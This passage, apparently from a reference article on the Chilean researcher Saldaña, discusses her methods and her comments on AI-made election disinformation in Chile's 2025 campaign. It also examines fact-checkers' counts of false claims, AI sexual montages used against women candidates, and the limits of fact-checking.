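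The sample also excluded every thread with more than 100 comments, although stories about feminism averaged 315 comments and those about LGBTQ+ people averaged 384. A limit may be sensible to keep the coding manageable or the threads comparable, but the excluded threads could have been nastier than the coded ones, or simply longer.

### What surveys miss

The comments show what these Facebook users wrote when no researcher was asking. In a survey, few would probably admit to insulting immigrants online. Rosenberg, Saldaña and Porath (2023) likewise studied unprompted political talk in *Engaged and Uncivil?*, analysing 2,000 tweets posted during a televised presidential debate.

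Interviews can reveal decisions that audiences never see, and may help explain why people in Saldaña's 2022 panel who got their news from television, radio and print were more likely to believe false claims about the draft constitution. Reporters who depend on politicians for access, and who write with politicians in mind, might pass on their claims too readily. This explanation still needs testing, because the earthquake interviews were about three news websites eight years before the panel.

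Researchers can learn little from comments about the people who write them. The students had to guess gender from usernames, and they had no information about age, education or political views. The data also don't include people who read the comments without posting. Saldaña and Proust cite earlier research in which uncivil comments lowered readers' opinion of the article above them. Testing whether this happened at Radio Bío Bío would require asking its readers, or showing the same story to some people with the comments and to others without.

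## Current research and public comments on AI-made disinformation

Saldaña's main public comment on AI-made disinformation is a short statement to a newspaper in December 2025 about generative AI, the systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. She spoke as an expert on misinformation, and her known research from around that time deals with other subjects.

### Grants, projects and recent articles

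In their article on audience fact-checking, Saldaña and Santos acknowledge grant 11230980 from Fondecyt, Chile's public fund for individual research projects. It is an "Iniciación" grant, for early-career researchers. The acknowledgement doesn't make clear which of them holds it, and omits its title, aims and dates. The grant may not be about fact-checking, because researchers can use new funding to write up older data, and the article's survey dates from 2020.

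*Memoria 2023*, the annual report of the UC research ethics committee CEC-CSAH, lists Saldaña as principal investigator of "Digital journalism in Latin America – a historical overview", which the committee approved that year. The committee has separate procedures for research with participants and research with private data, so the project presumably relies on more than published sources. Researchers must renew approval every year while a project continues, so the 2023 list doesn't show whether the work is still going on. The list doesn't name a funder, and this may or may not be the project funded by the Fondecyt grant.

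In *My Private–Public Sphere*, Pavez, Saldaña and colleagues (2025) studied women who mistrust the news, using a survey of 2,117 people and two focus groups. They found that women actively select the news they take in to protect their own mental well-being and that of their loved ones, and described them as both curators and guardians of information. The MEPOP poll that Morales and Pérez-Cosgaya used also had 2,117 respondents, so the two studies may share their data.

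Neither the title of the history project nor the abstract of the 2025 article mentions AI. Other Chilean researchers are studying it directly. Claudia Mellado has a Fondecyt project on how AI is changing journalism and its relationship with audiences, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Proyecto investigará cómo la IA está transformando el periodismo* (2026). Mellado says the public often can't see where Chilean journalism uses AI.

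### The 2025 election and the count of false claims

Chile elected a president and a parliament in 2025, and José Antonio Kast won the presidency. On 28 December, El Polígrafo, the fact-checking section of the newspaper *El Mercurio*, published its ninth annual review of false claims. Its journalists found at least 340 in 2025, up from 332 the year before. Politics accounted for 72% of the 2025 claims, migration for 8% and security for 7%.

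Many of the claims were about candidates' supposed plans, such as that Kast would abolish the state's guaranteed pension or that his opponent Jeannette Jara would expropriate the pension funds. Others cast doubt on the election itself, such as the claim that the electoral service had altered the results. There were also stories about agreements to bring more than 500,000 people to Chile from India or Gaza.

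The journalists counted items, excluding parodies, that had circulated on open social networks or WhatsApp between 1 January and 15 December and that they or another fact-checking project had examined. The total therefore depends on how many items the fact-checkers had time to examine, as well as on how many falsehoods there were. A small team working at full capacity might report a similar total each year even if the number of falsehoods changed.

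The count doesn't show how many of the 340 items were made with AI, how many people saw them or whether anyone believed them. An AI-made picture that reached 40 people and an edited video that reached two million would each count as one item. *El Polígrafo* calls all the items disinformation, but the method doesn't establish that the people who started the claims meant to deceive. Some of the candidates' false statements may have been honest mistakes.

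One figure is also inconsistent. The journalists write that almost half of the 246 political items concerned the presidential election, but their breakdown of the election items, 59 statements by candidates and 187 claims against them, adds up to all 246.

### From a false image to a false belief

Saldaña, whom the newspaper quoted as deputy director of MEPOP, said that disinformation in election years usually concentrates on politics, and particularly on candidates, campaign managers and people in authority. Her argument about AI then has three steps:

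1. AI tools have made it fairly easy to create images and video of people doing or saying things they never did or said.
2. The brain is less critical of visual information than of text, so people are more inclined to believe photos, memes and short clips.
3. People receive this material online, probably within trusted circles such as WhatsApp groups.

AI almost certainly makes visual fakes easier to produce, but that doesn't mean most fakes now come from AI. *El Polígrafo* printed ten of the year's most influential falsehoods and identified two as AI-made: a photograph of Kast with Donald Trump and a video of a pilot holding up a sign in support of another candidate, Johannes Kaiser.

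Several of the other examples relied on older tricks. Someone edited videos of the candidate Evelyn Matthei to make her seem hesitant, to support a false story that she had Alzheimer's disease. People shared images of a 2018 attack on Kast as if he had fallen over drunk, and pictures from southern Mexico as if they showed a caravan of migrants leaving Chile. Ten examples chosen by a newspaper are not a representative sample, and some of its captions don't explain how the fake was made. Still, the examples show that a real picture with a false caption can spread a false story, and is even cheaper than using AI.

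The argument depends most on the claim that people judge pictures less critically than text, for which Saldaña cited no study in her short comment. Researchers could test this by showing the same false story to randomly chosen groups as a written report, a photograph or a video. They would need to include true stories as well. They should also ask separately whether people think the event happened and whether it changed their opinion of the candidate, because someone may believe that Kast met Trump and think no better or worse of him.

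The Chilean evidence is indirect and gives Saldaña's claim little support. In her own 2022 panel, radio, which has no pictures, was among the news sources linked to belief in false claims, so visual persuasion can't be the whole explanation. But the survey used claims expressed in words, so it can't show how the same people would have reacted to a convincing fake video.

*A Study on Information Disorders on Social Networks* used items that professional fact-checkers in Chile had verified between October 2019 and October 2021. False information spread faster than true information and reached more users on Twitter and Facebook, but Instagram seemed less affected. This is the opposite of what one might expect if pictures make people less critical, since Instagram is the most visual of the three. However, people may share things they don't believe, and the data predate the AI tools Saldaña discussed.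 The study also found that users with weaker reading comprehension were more likely to share false information, which leaves open the possibility that visual fakes work better on some people than on others.

Saldaña was more cautious about WhatsApp, saying only that people "probably" receive such content in trusted circles. Her suspicion is reasonable, since a message from a sister carries an endorsement that an advertisement lacks, and outsiders can't easily see it or reply to it. Fact-checkers are therefore likely to miss much of what circulates in private groups, which makes a count like *El Polígrafo*'s a poor guide to how much such content exists.

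But trusted circles can also stop false information. The women in the study by Pavez and colleagues were selecting news partly to protect their families. If one of them recognises a fake and warns the others, their trust in her makes them less likely to believe it. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by showing people the same AI-made image, attributed to either a relative or a stranger, and then showing some of them another relative's doubts.

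Her comment doesn't cover the risk that, as people learn how easy it is to fake a video, they may start to doubt genuine ones. A politician caught on camera could then claim that the footage was AI-generated. A study that measured only belief in fakes would not detect this effect.

### Mendoza's warning and the attacks on women

The computer scientist Marcelo Mendoza, who also spoke to *El Polígrafo*, said that preliminary analyses showed "use and abuse" of generative content and that people in general find it very difficult to recognise. His concern differs slightly from Saldaña's worry that people don't examine pictures critically enough, because he thinks they may fail to spot a fake even if they do.

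If people are careless, a reminder to stop and think before forwarding a video might help. If they can't tell AI-made videos from real ones however hard they look, they need other evidence, such as a reliable label or a check of where the video came from. Neither researcher gave figures, and Mendoza said a detailed analysis was still to come.

Mendoza's research also covers written propaganda. According to Ingeniería UC's *Propaganda y desinformación en internet* (2025), an infographic about this work, tools such as ChatGPT have made the problem worse. The researchers are using language models to build tools that recognise the linguistic techniques of propaganda, and they want to identify the effects of coordinated campaigns on social networks. Saldaña's comment was about images and video, so it doesn't address what easily produced, fluent text might do.

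A year after the election, another report described how disinformation had targeted the two leading women in the race. Mala Espina Check and LatamChequea identified patterns of violence against women in the campaign, according to El Mostrador's *Estudio analizó cómo la desinformación buscó desacreditar a Matthei y Jara* (2026). Attackers used the candidates' age and appearance, and sexual montages made with AI, to undermine their political legitimacy.

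This supports Saldaña's point that AI makes it easy to show people doing things they never did. It also reveals a harm that her argument about belief leaves out. A sexual montage can humiliate a candidate and may discourage other women from running even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so proving it false would not undo the harm. But the attackers' aim is not evidence that they succeeded, and other research would be needed to determine whether the montages lost either woman votes.

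Some of Saldaña's colleagues want new rules. María José Labrador of the Universidad del Desarrollo told *El Polígrafo* that even the official television slots for campaign advertising had used AI and carried misleading content. She called for a rethink of both regulation and the ethics of using someone's image. Saldaña's frequent co-author Marcelo Santos goes further. In their 2026 column *Bots, trolls, fakes, IA*, he and João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos discuss Brazil's electoral rules and its demand for transparency about AI-generated content, and conclude that not regulating "is not an option". Saldaña herself has made no known statement on AI in newsrooms, AI regulation or wider risks from AI.

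### What fact-checkers can judge

In November 2023, two years before the election, Chileans were about to vote on a second constitutional draft, and each side was accusing the other of lying. Saldaña told El Mercurio (*¿Fakes, exageraciones o debate?*, 2023) that most of what she had seen of the campaign was interpretation, favourable or unfavourable to the draft, and that strikingly little of it could be confirmed or refuted with facts. She also said that people typically use the term "fake news" to discredit information and opinions that go against their own values.

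Two claims from the campaign against the draft show the difference between a checkable statement and a prediction. One advertisement said that the draft denied climate change. The journalists read the text and rated this false because article 212 committed the state to measures against climate change. A leaflet warned that schools could use conscientious objection to expel the children of parents who separated. This was a prediction about how schools would use a clause and whether courts would let them. The newspaper listed it among the campaign's controversies and exaggerations without a verdict. Sebastián Valenzuela, also of UC, explained in the same article that nobody can verify a claim about the future.

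By this standard, an AI-made photograph is a good subject for fact-checking. It supposedly shows a real event, so a journalist can look for the original image or ask the people in it. Claims about a candidate's plans are harder to check. A fact-checker can establish that Jara had not proposed expropriating the pension funds, but cannot establish what she would have done as president.

This also limits what anyone can conclude from *El Polígrafo*'s annual totals. A campaign full of misleading predictions would add few items to the count, even if it confused millions of voters, whereas crude AI images that fooled nobody could add dozens. Ingeniería UC makes the related point that propaganda can use true information and mislead through emphasis or wording. A language model could write many such messages without making a false statement that fact-checkers could correct.

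During the 2023 campaign, the UDI, a right-wing party that supported the draft, launched a website to refute what it called fake news from the other side. Mendoza thought it "very dangerous" for parties to decide what was true, because their own claims need checking too. He wanted them to leave that work to established fact-checking organisations.

Researchers also disagree about how much those organisations achieve. In *La fe en el fact-checking*, Amado and Waisbord (2025) reviewed recent publications and concluded that enthusiasm for fact-checking came before research on its impact, and that the evidence shows limits to both its theory of knowledge and its strategy. In the Chilean study by Bachmann and colleagues, however, professional fact-checks did correct false beliefs. Still, a correction helps only if people see it. Someone who gets a fake video in a family WhatsApp group may never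 visit a fact-checking site, and a relative who already keeps an eye on the family's news may be more likely to reach them.
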